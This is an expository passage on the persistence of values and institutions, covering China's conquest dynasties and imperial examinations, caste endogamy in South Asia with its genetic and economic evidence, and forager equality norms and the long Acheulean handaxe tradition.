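The conquerors were vastly outnumbered. They could seize a province with horsemen, but to work out and collect the grain that each of a million farms owed, they needed people who could read the land registers and write to every county in Chinese. Nearly all the men with these skills were scholars trained on the classics. These scholars, and the landowners who dealt with them, were more willing to serve a ruler who performed the sacrifices and issued the calendar as a proper emperor should. The conquerors' sons then grew up with such scholars as tutors and ministers.

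Chinese political theory made this bargain easier. Under the doctrine of the Mandate of Heaven, Heaven gives the right to rule to whoever governs well and takes it from those who govern badly. The doctrine did not require an emperor to come from a particular family or people, so a victorious outsider could claim the mandate, much as foreign kings in Egypt could become pharaohs.

Around 1230, some Mongols proposed emptying north China of farmers and turning it into pasture. Yelü Chucai, an adviser descended from the Liao royal family, replied that taxes on the same land could bring in 500,000 ounces of silver, 80,000 pieces of silk and more than 20,000 tons of grain a year. The Mongol ruler Ögedei let him try, and Yelü Chucai raised the revenue.

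### Four conquest dynasties compared

| Dynasty | Rulers | Territory in China | Examinations | What the rulers kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao, 907–1125 | Khitans | A strip of the north | Regular from 988, for Chinese subjects | A northern administration for Khitans and a southern one for Chinese |
| Jin, 1115–1234 | Jurchens | The north | From the 1120s, with a second examination in the Jurchen language from 1173 | Hereditary Jurchen military units |
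| Yuan, 1271–1368 | Mongols | All | No regular examinations until 1315 | Different legal categories for Mongols, other foreigners, northern Chinese and southern Chinese |
| Qing, 1644–1912 | Manchus | All | From 1646 | Hereditary military units called banners, and posts reserved for Manchus |

The Liao used the examinations to recruit Chinese officials and did not want Khitans to sit them. When a Khitan passed in the mid-eleventh century, the emperor had the man's father flogged 200 times for letting him compete. The Jin emperor Shizong (r. 1161–1189) banned Jurchens from taking Chinese surnames, but he also had the Confucian classics translated so that Jurchens could study them in their own language.

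The Yuan came closest to ending the examinations. The Mongols held one round in north China in 1238 and then stopped for more than 70 years. In the south, which they finished conquering in 1279, the gap lasted about 40 years. Meanwhile they filled offices by promoting clerks, appointing officials' sons and hiring foreigners. So although conquerors needed literate administrators, they could find them without examinations.

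In 1313, Emperor Renzong, who had studied with a Confucian tutor, ordered the examinations restored, and the first national round took place in 1315. Half of the top degrees were reserved for Mongols and other non-Chinese candidates, who sat easier papers. A chief minister cancelled the examinations again in 1335, and the court revived them after he fell from power in 1340. Restoring the examinations required both an emperor who wanted them and scholars who had kept teaching the classics in their homes and in private academies.

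Renzong's order made Zhu Xi's commentaries the standard for answers on the Four Books. The Ming and Qing kept this standard until 1905. A Mongol emperor thus chose the most rigid version of the canon, which lasted nearly 600 years.

### Did the conquerors become Chinese?

The traditional explanation for this continuity is that China absorbed its conquerors. Rawski (2012) defines this thesis, sinicization, as the claim that all non-Han peoples (those outside the Chinese ethnic majority) who entered the Chinese-speaking world assimilated into Chinese culture. She adds that it let historians fit periods of foreign rule into a seamless story that ends with the modern nation.

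Karl Wittfogel and Feng Chia-sheng rejected the thesis in their 1949 history of the Liao. They estimated that the Liao ruled about 750,000 Khitans and 2.4 million Chinese, and found that the two groups influenced each other without merging. The Khitan court kept moving between seasonal camps, and Khitans had their own scripts. Wittfogel and Feng thought that conquerors had strong reasons to preserve the differences their privileges depended on, and that full absorption came, if at all, only after they lost power.

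Historians later had the same argument about the Qing. Rawski (1996), in *Reenvisioning the Qing*, sided with new scholarship that attributed the dynasty's success to its cultural ties with the non-Han peoples of Inner Asia. Qing emperors presented themselves as khans to the Mongols and as patrons of Buddhism to the Tibetans. Ho (1998), in *In Defense of Sinicization*, replied to what he saw as an attack on his work from the 1960s. According to Chappell and Jenco (2020), he held that Manchu rule succeeded because the Manchus assimilated to Chinese norms.

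Ho's explanation may fit the Chinese provinces, where the Manchus were governing through the examinations within two years of taking Beijing, while Rawski's may fit Mongolia and Tibet, where a Confucian degree counted for little. The dispute is also political, because it bears on whether those regions have always belonged to China. Wu (2016), in *New Qing History*, suggests that scholars should stop treating sinicization as beyond dispute.

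Value lock-in depends on whether the people with power held Confucian values or only used them. The Qing emperors studied the classics seriously and wrote about them at length. But they put Manchu power ahead of Confucian values when they forced Chinese men to shave their foreheads and wear a queue, or long braid. Confucians taught that sons should not harm the bodies their parents had given them.

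### The end of the examinations and the dynasty

The Taiping Rebellion, which began in 1850 and in which at least 20 million people died, was the first great threat to the order in its last century. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, had repeatedly failed the entry-level examination and came to believe that he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers destroyed Confucian temples, but his government held examinations, with his own version of the Bible among the texts, so even an enemy of the canon found the institution useful.

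Families with a stake in the Confucian canon helped save the Qing dynasty from the Taiping Rebellion. Zeng Guofan, who held the highest examination degree, raised an army in his home province and called on scholars to defend the teachings of Confucius. The government increased examination quotas to reward contributions to the war, and the rebellion failed in 1864.

Foreign powers were harder to absorb or defeat. Britain, France and Japan beat China in a series of wars between 1839 and 1895. None of them needed Chinese scholars to teach it how to govern, and Japan showed how an Asian monarchy could adopt Western schools and weapons. Chinese critics blamed the examinations for testing the classics rather than science or engineering. In January 1904 the court approved a plan to phase them out within a decade. But after Japan defeated Russia, the Empress Dowager Cixi abruptly abolished them on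 September 2, 1905. Her officials argued that students would not commit themselves to modern schools as long as they could still hope for an examination degree, the same incentive that had preserved the canon.

Bai and Jia tested whether abolishing the exams encouraged revolution. The government had given each of 262 prefectures a fixed quota of successful candidates that bore little relation to its population, so men in some prefectures had much better prospects than men in others. Bai and Jia recorded the home prefectures of 1,277 members of revolutionary groups between 1900 and 1906. After abolition, prefectures with about twice as many quota places per person became 7.7 percentage points more likely to produce revolutionaries, an increase of nearly half the average rate. They were also about five points more likely to have an early uprising in 1911, a difference equal to about a third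 of the average rate.

The main comparison is between the same prefectures before and after 1905, so it accounts for lasting differences between regions. Quotas also had no relationship with the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901, which suggests that high-quota places were not simply more rebellious. Bai and Jia think the most likely explanation is that abolition hurt commoners who had hoped to join the elite. Hu Hanmin, a revolutionary leader, later asked who would have followed the revolution if the examinations had continued.

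The study can't show that the dynasty would have survived otherwise. Revolutionary groups had existed since the 1890s, many Chinese resented Manchu rule, and the decisive uprising, at Wuchang in October 1911, began among soldiers. Abolition probably sped up a collapse that had several causes.

Men who overthrew earlier dynasties had usually tried to found new ones. After 1912, attempts to revive the monarchy failed. President Yuan Shikai declared himself emperor in late 1915 and gave up the title within about three months. In 1917 a general put the last Qing emperor back on the throne, but the restoration lasted twelve days.

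Some effects of the examination system may remain. Ting Chen, James Kung and Chicheng Ma compared 278 prefectures and estimated that doubling the number of highest-degree holders per person in the Ming and Qing periods led to 8.5 percent more years of schooling in 2010. In his endnotes, MacAskill cites the World Values Survey, which groups China and South Korea among "Confucian heritage" countries with unusually secular values, though he considers this suggestive rather than conclusive. If these effects are real, the habit of investing in education has outlasted the study of the books that the examinations required.

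## Caste endogamy in South Asia: a rule enforced without a central authority

Some communities in South Asia have practised caste endogamy, or marrying only within one's own caste, for 2,000 years or more, under Buddhist, Hindu, Muslim and British rulers. No court, church or ministry was in charge of it, so nobody could have ended it with a single decree, as happened to China's examinations in 1905.

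### Varna, jati and Ambedkar's argument

The English word "caste" refers to both varna and jati. Varna is a ranking of society, with priests (Brahmins) at the top, followed by warriors (Kshatriyas), merchants, farmers and artisans (Vaishyas), and labourers (Shudras). Below them all are the Dalits, whom the other groups treated as untouchable. A jati is a much smaller community, usually with a traditional occupation. In The Caravan's *The Collision that Formed India* (2018), the geneticist David Reich says there are at least 4,600 jatis, and by some accounts around 40,000.

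Each jati has a place in the varna ranking, but people mostly marry within the jati, so two families of the same varna may still refuse to intermarry. The group people marry within can be even smaller. Gujarati Patels, for example, marry within a subgroup called a *gol* but outside their own lineage.

B. R. Ambedkar, who later chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, argued in *Castes in India* (1916) that endogamy is the only feature peculiar to caste. He explained child marriage, widow burning and the ban on widows remarrying as ways of keeping a caste closed. A closed group, he reasoned, has to keep its numbers of marriageable men and women roughly equal. A widow upsets the balance because she might marry an outsider, or marry a man in the group whom a younger woman needs as a husband. The group could prevent both by burning her on her husband's funeral pyre or forbidding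 her to remarry. In his account, a widower could marry a girl from the next generation, which led to child marriage. However, many lower-ranking castes let widows remarry and still stayed endogamous, so these customs can't have been essential.

He also denied that any lawgiver had created caste. In his view the Brahmins closed their group first, and others either copied them or found that they had nobody else to marry.

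A community in what is now Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, could have kept the same marriage rule under the Satavahana kings, the Kakatiyas, the Vijayanagara empire, the sultans of Golconda, the Mughals, the British and the Republic of India. Religious change did not reliably end the rule, since many Indian Muslims, Christians and Sikhs also marry within caste-like groups.

States sometimes helped enforce caste endogamy. The Peshwas, who governed much of western India in the eighteenth century, ruled on caste disputes. Many jatis also had councils that could expel a member, but no council had authority beyond its own community, and the rule outlasted every government that supported it.

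### How geneticists date the end of mixing

Most Indians descend from a mixture of two ancient populations, which Reich and his colleagues call Ancestral North Indians and Ancestral South Indians. The northern population was related to Europeans, Central Asians and Near Easterners, while the southern one had no close relatives outside the subcontinent. A child with one parent from each population had some chromosomes of entirely northern ancestry and others of entirely southern ancestry. In each later generation, paired chromosomes swapped pieces at one or two places before parents passed them on, so the unbroken stretches of either ancestry became shorter.

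Geneticists measure distance along a chromosome in morgans, where one morgan is the length in which they expect one break per generation. After t generations, the chance that no break has occurred between two points d morgans apart is e^(−td), and unbroken segments average very roughly 1/t morgans. Segments about a hundredth of a morgan long would suggest that the populations mixed about 100 generations ago, or about 2,900 years ago at 29 years per generation.

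*Genetic Evidence for Recent Population Mixture in India* (Moorjani, Thangaraj and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to 73 groups and estimated that the mixing occurred between about 1,900 and 4,200 years ago. The paper concluded that mixture was once common in India, then became rare even between closely related groups because of a shift to endogamy.

However, geneticists can use the segments to date the mixing directly, but the marriage rule only indirectly. Once two neighbouring groups have the same blend of ancestry, marriages between them don't create new long segments. Geneticists using this method alone could therefore miss centuries of intermarriage.

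Basu, Sarkar-Roy and Majumder (2016), in *Genomic reconstruction of the history of extant populations of India*, studied 367 people from 18 mainland and two island populations. They found that endogamy replaced mixing about 70 generations ago among upper castes who spoke Indo-European languages. They link this change to strictures enforced through the state machinery of the Gupta dynasty, which ruled much of northern India from about 320 to 550 CE. Other groups, including Brahmins in West Bengal, kept mixing for longer.

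If they are right, a state helped start a rule that later needed no state to enforce it. But the date depends on the assumed length of a generation. The Hindu's *Caste system has left imprints on genes* puts it at around 1,500 years ago, while *The Geographic Origins of Ethnic Groups in the Indian Subcontinent* converts the same 70 generations into more than 2,000 years.

| Assumed years per generation | Years in 70 generations | Approximate date of the change |
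|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,050 | 970 CE |
| 22 | 1,540 | 480 CE |
| 25 | 1,750 | 270 CE |
| 29 | 2,030 | 15 BCE |

The critic Vadivelu preferred a generation length of 13 to 18 years, which would place the change around the time of later foreign invasions of northern India. That range seems too short even where girls married very young, because generation length here means the average age of both parents at the births of all their children, including the youngest. With the 29 years that Moorjani and colleagues used, the change came about three centuries before the Guptas, too early for them to have started it.

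### The Vysya

Better evidence of endogamy comes from communities that began with few ancestors. Their members share long identical stretches of DNA inherited from the same founders. These stretches shorten over the generations, so geneticists can estimate from their length when the founders lived.

The Vysya are a middle-ranking community of several million people in southern India. Reich dates their founder event, the period when the community had few ancestors, to between 2,000 and 3,000 years ago. They have lived alongside other groups ever since, with no mountains or sea to separate them. He writes in The Caravan that if outsiders had contributed even 1 percent of each generation, the genetic signal of the founder event would have disappeared.

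Even a little mixing in each generation would eventually replace most of a group's original ancestry. If 1 percent of each generation's ancestry came from outside the group, the founders' share after 100 generations would be 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 percent. Two members would both carry founder DNA at any given place in the genome only about 13 percent of the time.

Reich, Thangaraj and others later examined more than 2,800 people from over 260 South Asian groups. In 81 groups, the founder events were stronger than those of both Finns and Ashkenazi Jews, two populations that geneticists study because of their founder events. Fourteen of the 81 groups had more than a million members. Such founder events can have serious medical effects, as in the Vysya, who have about 100 times the usual rate of an enzyme deficiency that makes certain muscle relaxants unsafe during surgery.

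Founder events are not unique to caste. *Reconstructing the history of founder events using genome-wide patterns of allele sharing* (Tournebize, Chu and Moorjani, 2022) found recent ones in 113 of 184 populations worldwide, often where geography isolated people. When the team applied its improved method to Reich's early Indian data, the results closely matched the earlier ones for all but one group. The dates are still rough. Reich puts the Finnish founder event around 2,000 years ago, whereas Tournebize and colleagues put it 120 to 245 generations ago, which is at least 3,300 years.

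More recent genomic work has refined the account of India's ancestry without overturning these dates. *50,000 years of Evolutionary History of India*, which draws on about 2,700 whole genomes, describes the northern and southern ancestral populations as themselves mixed. *Ancient genomes from Ladakh reveal 2800-year-old admixture between Tibetans and South Asians* suggests that people with ancestry like that of today's North Indian Brahmins already existed some 2,800 years ago. That date falls within Moorjani and colleagues' range, but the presence of this mixed ancestry doesn't show when endogamy began.

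Geneticists also can't tell from DNA how often people broke the rule. If a community expelled every couple who married across the boundary, a later genetic sample of its members would not include those couples' descendants. Many Vysya may have broken the rule, even if very few of them stayed in the community.

The evidence also has a selection problem, because a jati that abandoned endogamy a thousand years ago would have merged with its neighbours, and researchers could no longer sample it as a separate group. However, Reich points out that a group with many founders could have been strictly endogamous without leaving a detectable signal. The evidence therefore shows that the rule could last for 2,000 years in a crowded region, but not how often it did.

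### Akerlof's caste equilibrium

In 1888, the elders of Mohandas Gandhi's caste in Bombay told him not to study in England, because they thought their religion forbade the voyage. According to his autobiography, when he refused, the headman declared him an outcast and threatened to fine anyone who helped him or saw him off at the dock. Gandhi's brother-in-law, who was holding the money for the trip, then wouldn't hand it over, because he could not risk losing caste himself.

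The economist George Akerlof built a model around this kind of threat in his 1976 paper *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race and Other Woeful Tales*. He wrote mainly about which jobs people could do and whom they would trade with, but the same reasoning applies to marriage. People shun anyone who breaks the rule and anyone who fails to shun a rule-breaker. If everyone expects this, nobody gains by disobeying alone, so the rule is an equilibrium. It is also a self-enforcing norm, since the people subject to the rule do the punishing.

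Suppose a caste has 100 families, and each family gains 0.1 a year from every other family that deals with it, through exchanges such as loans, work and help in illness. A family in good standing deals with all 99 others, so it gains 9.9 a year. One family could marry its daughter to an outsider, a match worth 3 to the family.

If a family breaks the rule, the other 99 families shun it, so it gains 3 and loses 9.9. A sympathetic neighbour who joins in the shunning gives up 0.1 and still gets 9.8 from the remaining families. If the neighbour keeps dealing with the family, the other 98 shun the neighbour too, leaving the neighbour with 0.1. So everybody obeys, even if all 100 families dislike the rule and each would have 12.9 without it.

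The example assumes that the bridegroom's caste won't take the couple in. If it did, the bride's family might recover much of what they lost, so the rule is much stronger when both castes enforce it.

Several things could make the rule collapse:

- Enough families could break it together. If they keep dealing with one another, 71 families would each get 3 + 7.0 = 10, slightly more than the 9.9 they get by obeying. With 70 families, they would only break even.
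- People could stop expecting punishment. A family would break the rule if it expected fewer than 30 others to shun it, whether or not anyone's private opinions had changed.
- A family could find something to replace the community's help. A city job that made up more than 6.9 of the lost 9.9 would be enough.
- Offences could become easier to hide. A family would take the risk if its chance of being caught were below about 30 percent, though marriages are hard to conceal.

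The first of these has a historical parallel in the end of footbinding in China. The political scientist Gerry Mackie describes associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. In one well-documented rural area, footbinding went from nearly universal to almost nonexistent in about 30 years. The custom had lasted for centuries, so its age did not indicate how quickly it could end.

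In Akerlof's model, the threats that sustain endogamy would sustain almost any rule that people already expected others to enforce, including a rule that everyone must marry outside their caste. The model can explain why endogamy lasts once established, but not why Indian communities adopted it. Path dependence could therefore have played a large part in its adoption.

### Insurance and preference

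Good standing in a caste can bring substantial benefits. Kaivan Munshi and Mark Rosenzweig argue in *Networks and Misallocation* (2016) that rural caste networks act as insurance. After a bad harvest, a family can get gifts or loans from other members of its caste. A man who moves to the city can more easily avoid helping others in return, so his household may lose this help.

Two of their findings support this explanation. Men from households that were wealthy for their caste were more likely to migrate, as expected if these households paid more into the network than they received. Men from households with riskier incomes, which needed insurance more, were less likely to migrate. Munshi and Rosenzweig estimate that even small improvements in formal insurance would substantially increase migration. By Akerlof's logic, better insurance might also weaken the marriage rule, but their study does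 not test this.

Many families may prefer to marry within their caste even without the threat of punishment. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo, Maitreesh Ghatak and Jeanne Lafortune asked families who had placed marriage advertisements in a Bengali newspaper how they ranked the replies. *Marry for What?* (2013) reports that brides' families valued a husband being from their own caste about as much as his having a master's degree rather than no education.

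Families gave up little by following this preference, because each caste had plenty of educated and attractive candidates and they could usually find a similar match inside their own. In the example above, the gain from marrying out would then be close to 0 rather than 3, and a very mild punishment would deter it. Banerjee and colleagues therefore expect caste to remain important in marriage even as the economy grows.

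Preference and fear are hard to tell apart in such data. Parents who say they just want someone "from our community" may have formed that preference after seeing a cousin punished for marrying out. The difference affects how the rule might end. If people privately dislike the rule, it can collapse as soon as they discover that others dislike it too, but if they favour it, it will last until their children want something else.

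### How much did British rule create?

The historian Nicholas Dirks argues in *Castes of Mind* (2001) that caste as we know it today is a product of India's encounter with British rule. The British relied on caste as a simple way to describe and govern an unfamiliar society. In the 1901 census, officials tried to rank castes by social standing, and caste associations petitioned for higher ranks. Caste identities that had been local and often negotiable became something closer to a national system.

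Reich takes Dirks to be suggesting that strict endogamy itself might be mostly a colonial innovation. The genetic evidence against that claim is strong. Only nine or ten generations have passed since the East India Company won control of Bengal in 1757. If the Vysya had closed their community then, the stretches of DNA they share would be far longer than they are.

*Genetic Study Reveals Origin of India's Caste System* cites the Sanskrit scholar Michael Witzel as saying that the earliest texts mention classes but no segregation, and that an explicit ban on intermarriage first appears around 100 BCE, in the law code attributed to Manu. Even that code allows some marriages between high-ranking men and lower-ranking women, and it attributes many castes to mixed unions. A legal text is evidence of what its writers wanted, not necessarily of what people did, but the code fits reasonably well with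 the other evidence for a shift to endogamy around that time.

The genetic evidence is compatible with Dirks's broader argument. He does not say that the British simply invented caste, and DNA can't show what people thought a jati was, how they ranked it or how much it mattered in politics. Not every group had a history like that of the Vysya, and only about a third of the groups Reich's team analysed had founder events as strong as those of Finns or Ashkenazi Jews. In some places, British rule may well have hardened boundaries that people had previously crossed.

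A caste's rank was less stable than the rule of marrying within it. The anthropologist M. N. Srinivas described in 1952 how a low-ranking caste could rise within a generation or two by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting Brahmin rituals, a process he called Sanskritization. The whole jati moved up together and could remain endogamous as it did. Reich gives the example of the Gujjars, whose rank varies by region, probably because some of them successfully argued for a higher one.

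Occupations have changed even more. Most members of potter and oil-presser castes no longer do that work. A historian who defined caste as a fixed ranking of hereditary jobs would say it has largely broken down, while one who defined it by marriage, as Ambedkar did, might say it has hardly changed.

### Law, cities and schools

Marriages across caste lines are still rare. In the India Human Development Survey of 2011–12, the usual source for national figures, they made up 5 to 6 percent of marriages. Tridip Ray, Arka Roy Chaudhuri and Komal Sahai used the survey to compare couples who married in different years and found no upward trend over about four decades. Estimates from other surveys reach 10 percent, partly because researchers define castes differently.

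The law has changed far more than marriage practice. India validated marriages between Hindus of different castes in 1949, and its 1950 constitution abolished untouchability and banned caste discrimination by the state. Since 2013 the central government has offered money to some inter-caste couples in which one partner is Dalit. These measures stop the state from penalizing people who marry outside their caste, and sometimes protect them from violence, but they can't make relatives attend the wedding or lend the couple money afterwards. In a 2019–2020 Pew Research Center survey, 64 percent of Indian adults said it was very important to stop women in their community from marrying into other castes.

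City life has weakened endogamy less than other caste rules, such as those about who may eat together. The mostly urban, middle-class families in the newspaper study still strongly preferred to marry within their own caste. Caste networks can also adapt to cities. In an earlier study of Bombay, Munshi and Rosenzweig found that lower-caste networks continued to steer boys towards local-language schools and traditional working-class jobs, even as the rewards for office work rose. Girls, who had never benefited much from these networks, switched quickly to English-language schools.

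Ray and his colleagues found no association between a couple's own education and their chance of marrying across caste lines. But couples were about a third more likely to do so if the husband's mother had ten more years of schooling, presumably because parents still arrange most marriages.

The flat trend doesn't guarantee that the rule will last. In the example of the 100 families, intermarriage could stay near zero for generations and then spread quickly once people expected few others to object. Gott's rule couldn't predict such a change because it uses only a custom's age.

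## Foragers and the Paleolithic: equality norms and very slow change

Foraging, or living by hunting, fishing and gathering wild food, is much older than caste endogamy. Everyone lived this way until about 12,000 years ago. If our species is 300,000 years old, foraging covers about 96 percent of its history. A value that foragers kept for even a tenth of that time would have lasted much longer than anything in Egypt or China.

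One claim about the Paleolithic, the long age of stone tools before farming, is that foragers kept a norm of political equality for tens of thousands of years. The evidence for this comes mostly from foragers whom outsiders met in the past two centuries. A separate claim is that culture in general hardly changed during the period. The evidence for that comes mostly from stone tools, many of which earlier human species made.

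### Insulting the hunter's meat

*Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (Lee, 1969) describes how Lee bought the largest ox he could find as a Christmas gift for the !Kung, the foragers he was studying in southern Africa's Kalahari Desert. For days, they told him it was old and thin. The ox turned out to be very fat, and they explained that they always insulted a hunter's meat, because a man who killed a lot of animals would start to think of himself as a chief.

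The !Kung disliked stinginess but considered arrogance worse. Lee reports in *Politics, sexual and non-sexual, in an egalitarian society* that they said of an arrogant man, "his pride will make him kill someone". They belittled one another's gifts and kills, and they nicknamed one man "Big Chief" because he had put on airs when he was young.

Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, gave a general explanation of such habits. He thinks humans are inclined to form hierarchies, like the other African apes, and that foragers stay equal only because the rest of the group unites against anyone who tries to rise. Among chimpanzees, a dominant male intimidates the others, whereas in a forager band the others jointly dominate the men who want that position. Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy.

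Boehm's *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) ranks the group's methods by severity. The mildest are criticism, ridicule and disobedience. When Inuttiaq, the prayer leader of a small Inuit band, began telling his congregation to stand at certain points in the service, people obeyed at first, but then more and more of them ignored him until he stopped. Against a more serious offender, the band can refuse to speak to him, expel him, replace him as leader or simply move away. As a last resort, it can kill him. Bands often have one of the man's own relatives do this, so that his family won't feel bound to take revenge.

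These sanctions work without a ruler, like the shunning that sustains caste endogamy. They mainly protect equality among adult men, and a man who could not give orders to his neighbours might still give them to his wife. Lee recorded 34 fights among the !Kung between 1963 and 1969. A man attacked a woman in 14 of them and a woman attacked a man in one, though Lee judged relations between the sexes fairly equal overall.

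Boehm's evidence is thin for such a broad theory, as he acknowledges. He searched scores of ethnographies and found a few dozen usable reports of sanctions, too few for statistics. Many of the execution stories probably came from oral tradition. But he knew of no nomadic band in which a bully had ruled for life or passed his power to an heir. The closest case was a shaman in Greenland who had killed repeatedly and was still unpunished when the explorers' reports ended.

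### Why it matters that people can leave

Sanctions alone could hardly keep a band equal forever. If a band faced one dangerous would-be ruler in each generation and had a 99 percent chance of defeating each one, its chance of never losing in 10,000 years, or 400 generations, would be about 2 percent.

The defeat of an equality norm in one camp matters much less if people can leave. Each year, about 13 percent of the !Kung moved permanently to another camp, and another 35 percent divided their time among two or three camps. If a bully took over a camp, most of its members might therefore soon leave for other camps, where the norm survived.

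The anthropologist James Woodburn, who studied the Hadza of Tanzania, thinks this freedom depends on how people get their food. P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies* quotes his description of immediate-return systems, in which people eat their food within days of obtaining it, store little and use easily replaced tools. In delayed-return systems, people wait for a yield or hold valuable assets, such as planted fields, fishing weirs or stores of dried food. They depend on particular people to help protect these assets, which they would lose if they left.

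Woodburn also describes customs that stopped anyone from building up wealth. Hadza men spent more time gambling than getting food, and metal-headed arrows, knives and beads kept changing hands. A man could not stake his bow or his simplest arrows, so even a heavy loser could feed himself. Every man also had weapons that could kill a sleeping rival, so making enemies was dangerous.

Woodburn argues that this kind of equality is a necessary part of immediate-return economies and occurs nowhere else. Boehm puts more weight on people's determination not to have a boss, and he found similar attitudes among herders and farmers in small independent communities. The norm should disappear once people have fields and storehouses to protect if Woodburn is right, but it could survive that change if Boehm is, at least as long as communities stay small.

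### Are recent foragers a guide to the past?

Boehm writes, in a passage quoted in *Hail Christopher Boehm*, that "before twelve thousand years ago, humans basically were egalitarian". *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) criticizes the reasoning behind such claims. Scholars assumed that equality was the original human condition because it was common among modern foragers, but modern foragers have histories as long as everyone else's.

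Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, give several reasons to doubt that recent foragers are typical of earlier ones. Farmers and industrial societies have taken over many of the best places to forage, such as the Nile valley. Many recent foragers also lived alongside farmers for centuries. The Mbuti of central Africa got an estimated 60 percent of their calories by trading with farmers, and the Penan of Borneo seem to have become mobile partly to collect forest products for Chinese merchants.

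The !Kung are a disputed case. Singh and Glowacki suggest that they once had stronger leaders, who lost authority as herders with chiefs of their own took control of the area. They cite a 1928 report that !Kung leaders inherited their position and had considerable influence. Lee instead thinks the idea of a !Kung headman arose because the Tswana and other newcomers wanted someone to deal with. He tracked down a man whom another anthropologist had identified as the rightful headman of a waterhole, and the man was astonished and then laughed. That anthropologist later withdrew the word "headman". Another man told Lee that they did have headmen, since "each one of us is headman over himself". But Lee was asking some 70 years after the Tswana arrived, so his informants may not have known what leadership was like before then.

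Some foragers were not egalitarian. The Calusa of Florida lived mainly on fish and planted very little, yet in the sixteenth century a hereditary ruler collected tribute from 50 to 60 villages. Singh and Glowacki list 34 regions where foragers were fairly settled, usually because food was plentiful and predictable, and they report substantial inequality in 17 of them. This evidence suggests that settled foragers were too common to treat as rare exceptions.

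Singh and Glowacki have weaker direct evidence for the Paleolithic. Only five of their 34 cases began before the Holocene, the warm period that started about 11,700 years ago, and only two of the five show substantial inequality. For earlier times, they reason from diet. People were systematically collecting shellfish by about 160,000 years ago, and in more recent times rich coastal food supplies have often led to settled and unequal societies. Rising seas have since covered much of the coast where archaeologists might have checked this.

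Wengrow and Graeber argue in *Farewell to the childhood of man* that Ice Age foragers consciously alternated between hierarchy and equality with the seasons, an idea they developed in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). Similarly, warrior societies on the North American Plains enforced order during the great buffalo hunts but lost that power when the tribe dispersed. At Sunghir in Russia, more than 30,000 years ago, mourners buried two children with about 10,000 ivory beads. That is hard to reconcile with simple equality, although a lavish burial could honour somebody unusual rather than somebody of high rank.

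If Graeber and Wengrow are right, some of these societies were egalitarian for only part of the year. A historian could still call the yearly cycle stable, but that would be a much broader description than "people refused to have chiefs".

Equality may well have been common in small mobile bands throughout the Paleolithic, but this doesn't mean that a single norm lasted the whole time. Foragers in the Arctic, the Kalahari and Australia restrained their leaders in similar ways, even though the ancestors of Aboriginal Australians separated from those of Africans more than 50,000 years ago. They might all have inherited the norm, but foragers often became unequal where food was plentiful, so it seems more likely that many groups developed it separately because armed people with few possessions and somewhere else to go don't tolerate domineering leaders. In that case, equality recurred when conditions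 suited it and was not fixed by an early decision or event.

### A million and a half years of handaxes

A handaxe is a stone flaked on both sides into a teardrop or oval with a sharp edge. Archaeologists call the tradition of making them the Acheulean. The oldest known examples, from Kenya, are about 1.76 million years old, and people in some places were still making them less than 200,000 years ago. The tradition therefore lasted more than 1.5 million years, or at least 60,000 generations of 25 years. Later handaxes tend to be thinner and more symmetrical, but many would be hard to date from their shape alone.

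Accurate copying of tools from one generation to the next may not be enough to explain such slow change, because even small errors accumulate. If each new handaxe differs from its model by a random 3 percent or so in length, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of copies, to about 30 percent after 100 generations. After 10,000 generations, or 250,000 years, a 15-centimetre handaxe would typically have become either about 3 metres long or less than a centimetre.

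Kempe, Lycett and Mesoudi (2012) tested this process by asking 200 people, in 20 chains, to match the size of a handaxe on a screen. Each person copied the previous person's result. The sizes in different chains drifted apart about as fast as the theory predicted. But 2,601 real handaxes varied less in size than they should have if copying errors had simply accumulated. Something other than accurate copying must have kept their sizes similar.

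Corbey and colleagues (2016), in *The Acheulean Handaxe*, suggest that the tool's shape was at least partly under genetic control, somewhat as the form of a bird's nest is, which would explain how it stayed so similar across continents and climates. Hosfield, Cole and McNabb (2018) replied that social learning fits the archaeological record better. Even if Corbey and colleagues are right, a genetic predisposition need not have specified every detail, and toolmakers might still have learned much of the skill from others.

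Another possibility is that people kept reinventing similar tools. A heavy cutting tool has to fit in the hand, and stone breaks in only a few useful ways, so anyone who made a bad handaxe would soon have had reason to change it. Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022) gave volunteers stones and a puzzle that required a cutting tool. Twenty-five volunteers who knew nothing about stone toolmaking techniques worked out for themselves how to strike sharp flakes. This is only modest support for reinvention, because a flake is much easier to make than a handaxe and the volunteers already knew that stone can cut.

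Small populations could explain why better tools took so long to appear. Joseph Henrich proposed a model in 2004, partly to explain why people in isolated Tasmania lost some of their tools. In his model, learners copy the most skilled person they know. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few do better. The average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how widely the copies vary and N is the number of learners. If α is seven times β, a group needs about 600 learners to keep its skill constant. If α is eight times β, it needs about 1,700. Smaller groups would gradually lose the skill, even if individuals sometimes improved on it. But Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the evidence linking population size to complex tools is weak, so this explanation remains speculative.

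These explanations can be combined, and different ones may hold for different periods. Paige and Perreault (2024) tried to find out when toolmakers began to depend on knowledge that no individual could have acquired alone. They counted the steps needed to make stone tools from the past 3.3 million years and compared them with tools made by other primates and in stone-flaking experiments, which took at most six steps. Ancient toolmaking stayed within that range until about 1.8 million years ago. Between then and 600,000 years ago, it took four to seven steps. After that, the most complex methods took as many as 18.

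So for more than a million years, people making handaxes may not have needed much inherited knowledge. They could still have learned from one another, since even a method that one person could invent is often easier to learn from someone else. Wooden tools and hunting techniques might have been more complex than stone tools, but they rarely leave a trace. Still, the first two-thirds of the Acheulean can't be good evidence that a tradition can last a million years, because making handaxes may not have depended on a tradition.

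Stone tools barely changed a million years ago, but later Paleolithic culture changed much faster. In Europe, archaeologists distinguish several cultures between about 43,000 and 14,000 years ago, including the Aurignacian, the Gravettian and the Magdalenian. Most lasted between a few thousand and ten thousand years.

### What tools reveal about values

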